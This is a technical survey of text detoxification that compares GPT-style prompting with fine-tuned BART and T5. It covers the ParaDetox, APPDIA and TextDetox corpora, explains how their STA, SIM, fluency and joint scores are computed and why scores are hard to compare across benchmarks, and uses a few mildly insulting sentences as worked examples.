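# Prompted language models compared with fine-tuned BART and T5 at rewriting toxic text

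## The detoxification task, its parallel corpora and the two kinds of rewriter

Text detoxification is the automatic rewriting of a toxic sentence into a non-toxic one with the same content. Researchers treat it as a case of text style transfer, in which a program changes the style of a text (from informal to formal, for example) but keeps its content. They mainly intend it for moderation. Platforms usually delete the abusive comments they find, but a rewriter could preserve what those comments contribute to the discussion.

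Some developers of detoxification systems fine-tune a fairly small model, such as BART or T5, on pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. Others instruct a general language model, such as GPT-3.5 or Llama 3, to rewrite toxic sentences, with no training for the task. Which approach works better depends a good deal on the test sentences and on how people wrote the reference rewrites.

The running example comes from *ParaDetox* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022), which gives two rewrites by crowd workers of the toxic sentence "so why would anyone believe this moron?" The rewrites are "so why would anyone believe this person?" and "so why would anyone believe somebody like him?" Both drop the insult and keep the doubt about the man's credibility.

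### What counts as toxic

The fullest definition of the task comes from TextDetox 2024, a competition in nine languages at PAN, a lab that runs shared tasks in text analysis. Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024*, describe a rewriter as a function that takes a source style (toxic), a target style (non-toxic) and a text x, and returns a text y. The output has to meet three conditions:

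- a style classifier σ labels the output non-toxic, σ(y) = non-toxic, where it labelled x toxic;
- a similarity function δ puts the two texts close enough in content, δ(x, y) ≥ t₁;
- a fluency function ψ rates the output well enough formed, ψ(y) ≥ t₂.

Whoever applies the definition chooses the thresholds t₁ and t₂. In practice, benchmarks replace them with graded scores for style accuracy, meaning preservation and fluency. The definition also does not require the smallest possible edit. In the running example, "Why should we trust him?" could satisfy all three conditions as well as the one-word swap does. A good part of the difference between fine-tuned and prompted systems depends on how much higher a benchmark scores the swap than the freer version.

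The competition covers a narrow range of abusive language. Dementieva and colleagues include sentences with vulgar or profane wording, whether the underlying message is neutral or toxic, and exclude hateful text that directly insults individuals or groups. The boundary is not sharply defined, since "moron" directly insults an individual and the ParaDetox workers rewrote that sentence without trouble. A more useful test is whether a sentence still communicates anything once the rudeness is removed. Very little would remain of "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?", which Logacheva and colleagues give as a sentence nobody should try to detoxify.

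### Collecting ParaDetox

Toxic sentences do not come with polite versions, so people have to write them. For ParaDetox, the English corpus used in most of the comparisons, Logacheva and colleagues hired crowd workers both to write the polite versions and to check them. Earlier style transfer projects had used experts to review the crowd's work.

They began with 7,000 sentences from each of three sources: the Jigsaw dataset of toxic comments, Reddit and Twitter. They selected sentences that a toxicity classifier labelled toxic with a confidence above 0.8, and limited the length to 5 to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) so that workers could read and rewrite them easily. Each sentence then went through three separate jobs on the platform Yandex.Toloka.

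In the first job, three workers each rewrote the sentence or pressed a button to say they could not. They could add a reason: the text was meaningless, it was not offensive, or removing the offence would change the meaning. In the second job, other workers judged whether the rewrite meant the same as the original. Rewrites that passed went to a third job, where workers saw only the rewrite and checked it for remaining insults or swear words. Three to five people labelled each item in the two checking jobs, and an aggregation method gave more weight to workers who tended to agree with the rest. The team accepted a label only if its confidence was above 90%.

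Workers were paid for a rewrite only if it passed both checks, and for an "I can't rewrite" only if at least one other worker had said the same. The paper argues that without the skip button, workers would have produced many poor rewrites of sentences that can't be rewritten well.

Of 21,000 sentences, 12,610 received at least one accepted rewrite, for a total of 20,437 rewrites. The whole corpus cost $811.55. Logacheva and colleagues divided it into 11,939 training pairs and 671 test pairs, a split that later work has kept. They also checked the test set by hand and removed sentences that could not be detoxified or that were still toxic after rewriting. Each test sentence has a single human reference.

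The workers edited lightly without being told to. They made 1.36 changes per sentence on average, and the average length fell from 12.1 to 10.4 words, which suggests that many of the changes were deletions. Removing or replacing a handful of common swear words made up more than a fifth of all edits in the Reddit and Twitter sentences, but only about 3% in the Jigsaw ones, where the offence more often lies in the phrasing. Some workers also tidied spelling and punctuation, and a few went too far and replaced neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms. These kinds of edits all appear in the references, so a model trained on the corpus may learn to make them.

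In the same paper, the team also tried to collect pairs more cheaply by searching ParaNMT, a very large collection of English paraphrases produced by machine translation. They looked for pairs with one toxic and one neutral sentence, and the checkers approved 1,393 of 6,000 candidates. Each candidate was much cheaper to process, but far fewer were approved, so an accepted pair cost about as much as one written from scratch.

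### What the skip button removes

The sentences that every worker gave up on fall into three groups. Some were unintelligible. Some did not seem toxic to people, such as "blaming everyone else for the hole that you dug is pathetic", and were included only because the classifier flagged them. In the rest, the insult is the message, as in "they simply are too stupid to do otherwise" or a bare string of obscenities.

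Other teams had the same problem and solved it in a similar way. The table lists the cases where they reported how many candidate texts they looked at and how many they kept, with percentages calculated from those counts.

| Corpus | Candidates examined | Kept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox (English) | 21,000 | 12,610 | 60% |
| APPDIA (English) | about 5,800 | about 2,000 | about 34% |
| TextDetox, Chinese | 1,380 | 1,031 | 75% |
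| TextDetox, Hindi | 2,328 | 1,007 | 43% |
| TextDetox, Japanese | 3,488 | 600 | 17% |

These shares only roughly measure how much toxic language can be rewritten, because the rejects include harmless texts and, for ParaDetox, failed rewrites. The Japanese figure is still informative, because most of the posts the annotator rejected from an anonymous discussion board were toxic throughout.

A high score on these tests shows that a model can remove the rudeness from a sentence that also has other content, but gives little indication of how it would handle the rest of a platform's abusive posts. A person has already rewritten each test sentence, so an acceptable rewrite exists even when a model declines to produce one.

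### APPDIA

The second English corpus is much smaller and its text is rougher. For *APPDIA*, Atwell, Hassan and Alikhani (2022) collected comments that moderators had removed from 14 Reddit forums on politics, personal views, gender rights and general questions. In their first look, more than 60% of removed comments seemed to have broken a local forum rule rather than been offensive. They therefore ran a classifier over new comments as they appeared, stored those it flagged as offensive, and later checked which ones moderators had removed. They kept only comments replying to a post or comment that was still online.

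Three sociolinguists, paid $30 an hour, reviewed the resulting pool. They discarded comments that were already inoffensive or that they could not clean up without altering the intent, and rewrote the remaining 2,000 or so. Their instructions distinguished local changes, which remove or replace particular words, from global changes, which recast the whole comment. They made a global change only when a local one was not enough. The 80-10-10 split into training, development and test sets leaves only about 200 comments for testing, so a difference of one or two points between systems on APPDIA means little.

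Atwell and colleagues use a broader notion of offence than TextDetox does, covering insults, profanity, hate speech and threats of violence. This makes it somewhat harder to maintain that rewriting preserves content. In one of their sample comments, the commenter rejects peaceful protest and calls on protesters to drag a politician out of his home for a public trial. In the rewrite, the commenter says that peaceful protest will not work and that protesters should go for a public trial. The missing threat was arguably part of what the commenter meant, so even experts writing references must decide how much meaning to give up.

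### The TextDetox sets

For TextDetox 2024, Dementieva and colleagues assembled 1,000 pairs in each of nine languages (English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Ukrainian, Russian and Amharic) and split each set into 400 development pairs and 600 test pairs. In the final phase, participants could see the development pairs in full but only the toxic half of each test pair. English and Russian also had larger training sets from earlier work, with 11,939 and 8,500 pairs. The other seven languages had only the 400 development pairs, so there is far less data for fine-tuning in Arabic or Amharic than in English.

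All the teams followed the ParaDetox steps of rewriting or skipping each text, then checking the rewrite's meaning, then checking its toxicity. Crowd workers wrote the Spanish and Ukrainian rewrites, while a few hired native speakers wrote the German, Hindi, Amharic, Arabic and Chinese ones. The English set of 1,000 pairs combines ParaDetox material with roughly 400 newly written pairs, so results on the English TextDetox set and on ParaDetox are not fully independent evidence.

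The following year's competition used the 400 development pairs as training data and kept the same 600 test sentences per language. It also added Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish (Hindi mixed with English), each with 600 test sentences and no training pairs. Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, report that they told the new annotators to rephrase wherever they could and delete toxic words only as a last resort, which is a different style from that of the ParaDetox crowd workers.

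Some of the new sets were also built partly with language models. For French, Llama 3.1 filtered out sentences it classified as impossible to detoxify, including about half of the most toxic ones from one of the two sources. Humans wrote all the French rewrites, because trial runs with model-written drafts had shown biases. For Hebrew, a prompted model wrote the first drafts and annotators corrected them. The Hebrew human references are therefore edited machine rewrites, and scoring outputs against them could favour prompted systems.

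### Fine-tuned rewriters and prompted models

BART and T5 are sequence-to-sequence models, which take one string of text and produce another. An encoder turns the input into numerical vectors. A decoder then generates the output one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token based on the input and the tokens generated so far. Both models are pre-trained on large amounts of general text, such as Wikipedia and web pages. mT5 and mT0 are multilingual relatives of T5.

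Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set of examples, here the pairs of a parallel corpus. The model receives the toxic sentence x and the training procedure adjusts its weights so that the human rewrite y becomes more probable. In symbols, it reduces the loss

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

where yₜ is the t-th token of the rewrite. After enough pairs like the running example, "person" becomes a likely continuation at the point where the input has "moron", and the words around it come out mostly unchanged.

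Pre-training taught BART to write English sentences but almost nothing about detoxification. When Logacheva and colleagues ran the model on their test set before any fine-tuning, it mostly repeated its input. A classifier labelled only 1% of the outputs non-toxic, and their similarity to the originals was 0.99. After the model was trained on ParaDetox, 89% of its outputs were non-toxic, with a similarity of 0.86.

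Prompting describes the task in the model's input and leaves its weights unchanged. A zero-shot prompt describes the task with only an instruction. In *GPT-DETOX*, Pesaranghader, Verma and Bharadwaj (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo an instruction to rephrase the sentence by replacing only the offensive, harmful and swear words and using the remaining words, followed by the sentence itself. A few-shot prompt adds worked examples to the instruction. Theirs lists between one and ten toxic sentences, each with its human rewrite, then gives the new toxic sentence and a blank for the model's rewrite.

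Few-shot prompting still needs a parallel corpus to supply its examples, which Pesaranghader and colleagues draw from the training halves of ParaDetox and APPDIA, but it uses far fewer pairs at a time. Their zero-shot and few-shot instructions are worded differently (the few-shot one asks for "respectful words" as replacements), so a gap between the two settings may not be due to the examples alone.

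In practice, the two kinds of rewriter differ in how they learn the corpus's conventions. BART is fine-tuned on thousands of rewrites by the same crowd workers who wrote the test references, including their light edits and occasional tidying. A zero-shot model has only the instruction to work from, so it might produce a polite paraphrase that is reasonable but that no ParaDetox worker would have written.

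### Copying and deleting

Two trivial baselines provide reference points for the scores. Duplicate returns the input unchanged, so it preserves the meaning perfectly but removes no toxicity. Delete removes every word that appears on a fixed list of obscenities and insults. If "moron" is on the list, the running example becomes "so why would anyone believe this?", which is grammatical and inoffensive but doubts a claim instead of a man. Deletion often does more damage, as in one sample from Logacheva and colleagues that becomes "at least one party gives a about humans after birth". Another of their samples, "to suggest otherwise is stupidly inflammatory", is left unchanged because none of its words are on the list.

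On the ParaDetox test set, Duplicate gets a joint score of 0.02 and Delete gets 0.46, compared with 0.68 for the fine-tuned BART. Delete does well partly because the crowd workers often also just deleted the toxic words. Its quality in other languages depends on the word lists, which in TextDetox range from 133 entries for Hindi to 141,000 for Russian, whose swear words take a great many forms. Nine of the 31 systems on the 2024 automatic leaderboard had a lower average than Delete, although at least one of them had attempted only two languages.

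The baselines also show why comparing scores across benchmarks is risky. Averaged over the nine original languages, Duplicate scored 0.126 in 2024 and 0.475 in 2025, and Delete rose from 0.302 to 0.536. The test sentences were the same in both years, but the organisers had changed the scoring. A joint score of 0.5 would have been among the best results in 2024, but in 2025 it would have been barely better than returning the toxic sentence unchanged.

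## How style accuracy, meaning preservation and fluency are scored

Researchers have mainly scored detoxification systems with three schemes, one from ParaDetox and two that the TextDetox organisers adopted in 2024 and 2025. Each scheme scores every output for style accuracy (STA), meaning preservation (SIM) and fluency (FL), and multiplies the three scores into a joint score, J. The schemes use much the same names for these scores but calculate them differently, with fluency changing the most. In the formulas below, x is the toxic input, y is the system's output and r is the human reference.

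### The ParaDetox scheme

Logacheva and colleagues score outputs with three neural networks and make no use of the human reference:

- STA(y) = 1 if a toxicity classifier labels y non-toxic, and 0 otherwise;
- SIM(x, y) = cos(e(x), e(y)), where e(x) and e(y) are embeddings of the two sentences;
- FL(y) = 1 if a grammaticality classifier accepts y, and 0 otherwise.

Over a whole test set, STA and FL are therefore shares of sentences, while SIM is an average.

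The toxicity classifier is a version of RoBERTa, a language model often adapted for classifying text. The team merged three Jigsaw datasets of labelled comments, split them in half, and trained a classifier on each half. The first classifier picked sentences for the corpus, and the second scored outputs. The first reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) of 0.76 on Jigsaw test data, so classifiers of this kind make a fair number of mistakes.

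An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a sentence, and the cosine measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Two identical sentences have a cosine similarity of 1. The embedding model was trained on paraphrase pairs from ParaNMT to place paraphrases closer together than unrelated sentences.

The grammaticality classifier is another RoBERTa model, trained on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA). CoLA consists of English sentences from linguistics publications, each labeled as acceptable or not.

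None of these scores needs a reference, so a developer can compute them for any output and use them to choose between candidate outputs.

### One product per sentence

The joint score for a test set of n sentences is

J = (1/n) Σᵢ STA(yᵢ) · SIM(xᵢ, yᵢ) · FL(yᵢ)

The three scores are multiplied for each sentence, and the products are then averaged, because a rewrite is only usable if it is non-toxic, faithful and readable. Style accuracy (STA) and fluency (FL) are each 0 or 1, so a sentence that fails either one gets a combined score of 0.

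Suppose that the Delete baseline processes three sentences. The outputs below are realistic, but the scores are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Input | Output | STA | SIM | FL | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| so why would anyone believe this moron? | so why would anyone believe this? | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| to suggest otherwise is stupidly inflammatory | (unchanged) | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
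| your types of examples are idiotic. | your types of examples are. | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.67 | **0.27** |

The three averages alone do not determine J. Their product is 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.40, but J is only 0.27, because the toxic output and the ungrammatical output are different sentences and each scores zero. If the second output had been both toxic and ungrammatical and the third had been neither, the averages would be the same, but J would be (0.8 + 0 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.57.

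The papers do not make it entirely clear whether J is calculated for each sentence and then averaged, or is the product of the three average scores. Logacheva and colleagues describe J as the multiplication of the three metrics, and Pesaranghader and colleagues write J = STA × SIM × FL, which could be read as a product of averages. Their published figures suggest that J is calculated per sentence. DLSM, an older system in the ParaDetox comparison, has averages of 0.76, 0.76 and 0.52, which multiply to 0.30, but its J is 0.25. The gap nearly disappears for stronger systems. The averages of the fine-tuned BART multiply to 0.68, the same as its J.

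### Why the human references score only 0.66

On the ParaDetox test set, the human references get an STA of 0.96, a SIM of 0.77, an FL of 0.88 and a J of 0.66. Fine-tuned BART gets a higher J, 0.68, even though it was trained on rewrites by the same people. This difference is due more to the scoring than to BART, and each of the three component metrics contributes to it differently.

The references score 0.96 on STA because the classifier labels 4% of them toxic, even though crowd workers had approved every rewrite and Logacheva and colleagues had checked the test set by hand. Most of these labels are probably errors. ParaGeDi, an earlier system that paraphrases under the guidance of a toxicity model, scores 0.99, but its outputs are unlikely to be less toxic than the references. Differences in STA above about 0.96 therefore carry little information. STA also doesn't measure whether an output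 keeps the meaning of the original. DRG-Retrieve, which looks up a non-toxic sentence with a similar meaning instead of writing one, scores 0.97 on STA but only 0.36 on SIM.

SIM has the opposite weakness, because a system that copies its input scores a perfect 1.0 and every change lowers the score, even removing the insult. Delete gets 0.93 and BART 0.86, while the human references get 0.77, the lowest of the four. Part of that loss comes from the detoxification that the task requires. A prompted model that rephrases more than the crowd workers did will score lower still, even if it preserves the meaning.

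A rewrite can have a high SIM even if its meaning has changed. CondBERT, which replaces toxic words with others that a language model proposes, turned "your types of examples are idiotic" into "your types of examples are very interesting". Most of the words are the same, but the opinion is reversed. CondBERT's average SIM is 0.77, the same as that of the human references, but human raters judged that only a quarter of its outputs kept the original meaning.

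The references do worst, relative to other texts, on fluency, scoring 0.88 against 0.91 for the unedited toxic sentences. Some of the rewrites are clumsy, such as "now i feel like worthless", and many keep the lower-case openings and missing full stops of the original posts. The workers tidied these inconsistently, and a classifier trained on edited sentences from linguistics papers is likely to score tidy sentences higher.

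Prompted models tend to write standard English by default, so the fluency score favours them. The GPT-3.5 outputs of Pesaranghader and colleagues have fluency scores between 0.96 and 0.99. Their zero-shot outputs have a J of 0.70, higher than that of the human references, with nearly the same STA (0.97) and a lower SIM (0.74). If their fluency had been 0.88, like that of the references, J would have been about 0.63. Their lead therefore comes entirely from the grammaticality classifier, and some of it probably reflects only capital letters and full stops.

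A system can therefore score a J above 0.66 on ParaDetox by editing less than the crowd workers did, by writing more standard sentences, or both, so a score that high doesn't show that it rewrites better than humans.

### TextDetox 2024: overlap with the reference

A grammaticality classifier for English was not much help for a competition in nine languages. For TextDetox 2024, Dementieva and colleagues kept the structure of the scheme but replaced all three measurements:

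- STA(y) = p(y), the probability of the non-toxic class according to a multilingual classifier;
- SIM(x, y) = cos(e(x), e(y)), with embeddings from LaBSE, a multilingual sentence encoder;
- FL(y, r) = ChrF1(y, r), the overlap in characters between the output and the human reference.

The organisers fine-tuned the classifier, a multilingual version of RoBERTa called XLM-R, on 2,500 toxic and 2,500 neutral texts per language. STA is now a graded score, so a harmless output loses points if the classifier rates it as only somewhat likely to be neutral.

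ChrF1 compares short runs of characters. Let P be the share of the output's runs that also occur in the reference, and R the share of the reference's runs that also occur in the output, each averaged over runs of one to six characters. Then

ChrF1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The organisers had some grounds for this choice. In *A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) had found that ChrF could stand in for human evaluation of detoxification to some extent, though automatic metrics were less reliable for the better systems. But ChrF1 does not measure fluency in the ordinary sense, because an ungrammatical sentence that shares most of its characters with the reference can score higher than a natural sentence that is worded differently.

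The running example makes the problem concrete. If "so why would anyone believe this person?" is the reference, the formula gives these values:

| Output | ChrF1 |
|---|---|
| so why would anyone believe this person? | 1.00 |
| so why would anyone believe this moron? | 0.83 |
| so why would anyone believe somebody like him? | 0.64 |
| Why should we trust him? | 0.16 |

The unchanged insult scores higher than the other crowd worker's rewrite, which had passed the same checks as the reference. The toxicity factor keeps the insult from getting a high J, but the fourth sentence's J cannot exceed 0.16, however polite and faithful the sentence is.

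The competition results show the same pattern. Delete scored an average ChrF1 of 0.69 in English, while a few-shot system that prompted the Chinese chatbot Kimi scored 0.54. In a sample of 100 sentences, human raters judged all of the Kimi rewrites at least as fluent as the originals, compared with 88% of Delete's.

Fine-tuned rewriters have an advantage under this scheme because they have learned the annotators' editing habits, which has little to do with quality. *SynthDetoxM* (2025), a paper on using language models to write detoxification data, keeps the 2024 scheme but calls ChrF1 a coarse approximation of fluency that may lower J.

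The human references get a ChrF1 of exactly 1 because they are compared with themselves, so their J depends only on the other two scores. In English these are 0.864 and 0.820, for a J of 0.711. Absolute toxicity scores depend on how well the classifier works in each language. The Chinese references have a J of only 0.201 because the classifier gives them an average non-toxic probability of 0.27, even though human raters considered nearly all of them less toxic than the originals.

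### TextDetox 2025: scores relative to input and reference

The organisers rewrote the scheme for the following year so that all three parts take the human reference into account. Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, describe and test the new metrics in more detail than the competition overview does. With p again for the probability that a text is non-toxic, the toxicity score (TOX, which takes the place of STA) is

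- 0 if p(y) < p(x), that is, if the output seems more toxic than the input;
- 1 if p(y) ≥ p(r), that is, if the output seems at least as clean as the reference;
- p(y) in between, on the natural reading of both papers.

Comparing each output with the reference corrects much of the error caused by a badly calibrated classifier. If a classifier gives every Chinese sentence a low non-toxic probability, the reference gets one too, and an output only has to match that probability. With this comparison, the Chinese references have a J of 0.850 instead of 0.201. Outputs also get no reward for being cleaner than the human rewrite, so a prompted model that produces very polite sentences gains nothing over one that just drops the swear word.

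Meaning preservation becomes a weighted mix of two similarities:

SIM(x, y, r) = 0.4 · cos(e(x), e(y)) + 0.6 · cos(e(y), e(r))

The weights come from Protasov and colleagues, who favored the reference because similarity to toxic wording can be misleading. In English, the LaBSE similarity between inputs and references averages 0.82, so under the 2024 scheme a copy of the input scored 1.00 and the human reference 0.82. Now the copy scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.82 = 0.89, and the reference scores 0.4 × 0.82 + 0.6 = 0.93. Ranking the reference first is more sensible, but the copy is still very close behind. The mix may not be the better measure of meaning, since Protasov and colleagues found that similarity to the input alone agreed best with human raters in five of the nine languages.

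For fluency, Dementieva and colleagues replaced ChrF1 with XCOMET-lite, a compressed version of a neural network built to judge machine translation. The network takes a source sentence, a translation and a reference translation, and returns a quality score. In TextDetox, the toxic sentence serves as the source and the rewrite as the translation. Because the network compares meaning as well as wording, a good paraphrase should lose far fewer points than under ChrF1.

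FL no longer isolates fluency. A rewrite that drops part of the content is likely to lose points in both SIM and FL. Protasov and colleagues tried a version of J without a separate SIM, reasoning that XCOMET-lite already covers meaning. A low FL in the 2025 results is therefore weak evidence that the sentences read badly.

Unchanged English inputs also score far higher than they should, with a J of 0.353. Since SIM and FL cannot exceed 1, their average toxicity score must be at least 0.353, which is high for sentences that nobody has detoxified. The rules allow two explanations. A copy is exactly as toxic as its input, so it avoids the penalty and keeps the non-toxic probability the classifier gave the input. A copy also gets full marks wherever the classifier rates the reference as no less toxic than the input.

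### Which J values can be compared

Four kinds of English output have scores under all three schemes. One TextDetox baseline translates other languages into English before rewriting, so for English input it is BART fine-tuned on ParaDetox.

| English output | ParaDetox | TextDetox 2024 | TextDetox 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the input | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| Delete | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| BART fine-tuned on ParaDetox | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
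| Human references | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

The two TextDetox columns cover the same 600 sentences, while the ParaDetox column covers a different set of 671. Between the two TextDetox years, the copy's score rose by 0.29, BART's by 0.18 and Delete's by 0.03, so no conversion factor could turn one scale into the other. Dividing by the score of the human references does not help either, because BART then scores 103%, 71% and 83% of the human level in the three columns. BART's score of 0.68 in both the first and last columns is a coincidence.

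Two J values can be compared if they come from the same scheme, with the same scoring models, on the same test sentences. In practice, this allows the following comparisons:

- **ParaDetox.** Pesaranghader and colleagues used the scheme and the test set of Logacheva and colleagues, so their GPT-3.5 results can stand beside the 0.68 of BART and the 0.66 of the references.
- **APPDIA.** Pesaranghader and colleagues applied the same formulas to this corpus, where the human references get an STA of 0.87, an FL of 0.95 and a J of 0.65. The systems they tested on APPDIA can be compared with one another, but not with systems on ParaDetox.
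- **TextDetox 2024.** Results are comparable within one language. *SynthDetoxM* and *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) follow the same formulas, so their figures belong on this scale wherever the test sentences match.
- **TextDetox 2025.** These results are also comparable only within one language, and never with those of 2024, even for the same system.

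Scores can't be safely compared across languages under any scoring scheme. In 2024, a J of 0.18 was a top result in Chinese but a very poor one in Ukrainian, where the references reached 0.79. Averages over several languages are comparable only if they cover the same languages.

Other papers define J differently. *Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer* (2023) scores each sentence 0 or 1 on all three components, including SIM, so J is the share of outputs that pass all three tests. The same paper criticizes detoxification research for lacking unified metrics and says the choice of metrics may be arbitrary. Scores from human raters and LLM judges are on still other scales.

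Small gaps in J mean little, even when the comparison is valid. On the 671 ParaDetox sentences, each good output adds roughly 0.0013 to J, so a lead of 0.01 amounts to about eight more good outputs.

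## What fine-tuned BART and T5 models learn from parallel pairs

A model fine-tuned on a parallel corpus learns to edit the offensive part of a sentence and copy most of the rest. Larger models have since outperformed both BART and T5, so the results below, which date from 2022 to 2024, are mainly of historical interest. They still matter for the comparison with prompting because later papers keep using the ParaDetox version of BART as a baseline.

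### From a training pair to an output

Fine-tuning reduces a loss called cross-entropy. While BART trains on the rewrite "so why would anyone believe this person?", the decoder always receives the crowd worker's earlier tokens, even where it would have predicted different ones.

BART copies its input almost perfectly before any fine-tuning, and this determines what it has left to learn. Suppose that each word and the question mark count as one token, and that the untrained model gives a probability of 0.99 to each of the seven tokens it can copy and 0.001 to "person". These numbers are invented, but the proportions are realistic. The loss is

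−7 ln 0.99 − ln 0.001 ≈ 0.07 + 6.91 = 6.98

About 99% of the loss comes from the one word that the worker changed. If the probability of the replacement, "person", rises to 0.4, the loss drops to about 1. Training therefore mostly changes how the model handles insults and does little to reduce copying elsewhere.

Another worker rewrote the same sentence with "somebody like him". Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often workers chose each continuation, so the model learns a range of edits, weighted by how common they are.

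When the model is in use, it has no human rewrite to follow, so the decoder builds on its own earlier tokens. It usually uses beam search, which keeps several partial sentences, extends each with likely next tokens and retains the most probable results. With two beams, the search might keep "this" (probability 0.6) and "somebody" (0.3) after "believe". If "person" then has a probability of 0.5 after "this", and "like" has one of 0.9 after "somebody", the two continuations score 0.30 and 0.27, and the search keeps both.

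Beam search favours common edits, which may explain why BART's replacements are often bland. In samples from Logacheva and colleagues, BART changed "your types of examples are idiotic" to "Your types of examples are not good", and changed a vulgar remark about the economies of Venezuela and Iraq to a statement that they "are still bad".

The size of the edits depends heavily on the training pairs. The ParaNMT pairs differ by 2.54 changes per sentence, nearly twice as many as the ParaDetox pairs. BART's outputs had a similarity to the input of 0.81 after training on 1,393 ParaNMT pairs, and 0.86 after training on 1,000 ParaDetox pairs. In *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024) trained BART on rewrites by ChatGPT, and its similarity on the ParaDetox test set was only 0.64. BART therefore learned to edit lightly partly from the rewrites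 of the ParaDetox crowd workers.

### Scores on ParaDetox and APPDIA

The strongest earlier systems, CondBERT and ParaGeDi, learned from separate collections of toxic and neutral text. The table compares them with BART on ParaDetox. It also includes the fine-tuned models' APPDIA scores, which Pesaranghader and colleagues took from the original APPDIA paper.

| Test set | System | STA | SIM | FL | J |
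|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | CondBERT | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| ParaDetox | ParaGeDi | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| ParaDetox | BART | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| APPDIA | BART | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| APPDIA | T5 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.70 |

BART has the lowest style accuracy of the three ParaDetox systems but the highest meaning preservation. A system trained without pairs has no direct evidence of which parts of a toxic sentence a person would keep. In one sample, the writer swears at someone and refuses to obey. ParaGeDi turned this into a promise to obey, while BART produced "I won't do what you tell me."

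BART's lead of 0.06 in J probably understates the improvement. Human raters checked 200 outputs per system and accepted 76% of BART's on all three criteria, against 37% for ParaGeDi and 15% for CondBERT. Khondaker and colleagues reproduced BART's J of 0.68 by running the same model on the same test set, but a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on the ParaDetox pairs reached 0.78.

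On APPDIA, T5's advantage over BART comes entirely from style accuracy and fluency. The nine-point gap in style accuracy is about 18 of the roughly 200 test comments, which suggests that T5 is the better architecture but doesn't establish it. Khondaker and colleagues trained both models on the same ChatGPT rewrites. T5 did better on the ParaDetox test set, with a J of 0.61 against BART's 0.57, but BART did better on text from platforms that neither model had seen in training, with 0.58 against 0.51.

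### How many pairs are enough

Logacheva and colleagues trained the same BART model on several sets of pairs and tested each version on ParaDetox.

| Training pairs | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ParaDetox training pairs | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| ParaDetox, one rewrite per sentence | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 from ParaDetox | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 1,393 from ParaNMT, checked by people | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
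| 500,000 from ParaNMT, selected automatically | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.48 |

Fine-tuned on only 1,000 ParaDetox pairs, BART matches the J score of CondBERT and ParaGeDi. Training on the rest of the corpus raises J by 0.06, entirely through better style accuracy. Similarity and fluency hardly change because they were high before training started. The extra pairs presumably contain more kinds of insult and more ways of replacing them.

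For detoxification, the quality of the training pairs matters more than their number. A model trained on 500,000 automatically selected pairs performed worse than one trained on 1,393 pairs that people had approved. Logacheva and colleagues conclude that 1,000 good pairs are enough for high-quality detoxification, but they warn that this conclusion rests on automatic scores and needs further investigation.

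In a related experiment, Khondaker and colleagues continued training the finished ParaDetox model on 100 to 1,000 additional pairs written by ChatGPT. The results are therefore not a training curve from scratch. The similarity column below reports BERTScore, which compares the token embeddings of the two texts, so its values are not comparable with SIM scores.

| Additional pairs | Non-toxic outputs | BERTScore | Fluent outputs |
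|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 0.967 | 88.5% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 0.972 | 88.1% |
| 500 | 91.8% | 0.970 | 90.2% |
| 1,000 | 93.4% | 0.965 | 92.1% |

The first few hundred pairs made almost no difference to toxicity, and at some sizes the share of non-toxic outputs was slightly below the starting point. The share then rose slowly, while similarity gradually fell. Adding 1,000 pairs made about 22 more of the 671 outputs non-toxic. A model already trained on ParaDetox therefore gains little on the ParaDetox test from a small supplement, although it could matter more on other kinds of text.

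### Training a prefix instead of the whole model

Full fine-tuning changes every weight and produces a separate copy of the model for each task. Prompt tuning uses the same loss but requires fewer resources, because it leaves the model's weights fixed and trains only a small set of additional vectors.

The simplest version of prompt tuning puts trained vectors in front of the embedded input, as if they were extra words. For detoxification, *You Only Prompt Once* (He, Zannettou and colleagues, 2023) used a larger variant called prefix tuning, which supplies trained vectors at every layer of T5. The vectors do not correspond to readable words. Despite the name, the method needs a parallel corpus and a training run, so it is closer to fine-tuning than to writing an instruction for a chatbot.

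In one study, researchers trained prefixes on 9,551 ParaDetox pairs for five passes through the data and tested them on another 2,388. They measured toxicity with Perspective, a Google service that rates text from 0 to 1, so the scores are on a different scale from STA.

| Text | Average toxicity | Share above 0.7 | Similarity to input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic originals | 0.775 | 77.8% | 1.000 |
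| Human references | 0.166 | 0.0% | 0.828 |
| BART, fully fine-tuned | 0.180 | 1.3% | 0.862 |
| T5-small, prefix | 0.253 | 8.1% | 0.910 |
| T5-base, prefix | 0.224 | 5.1% | 0.920 |
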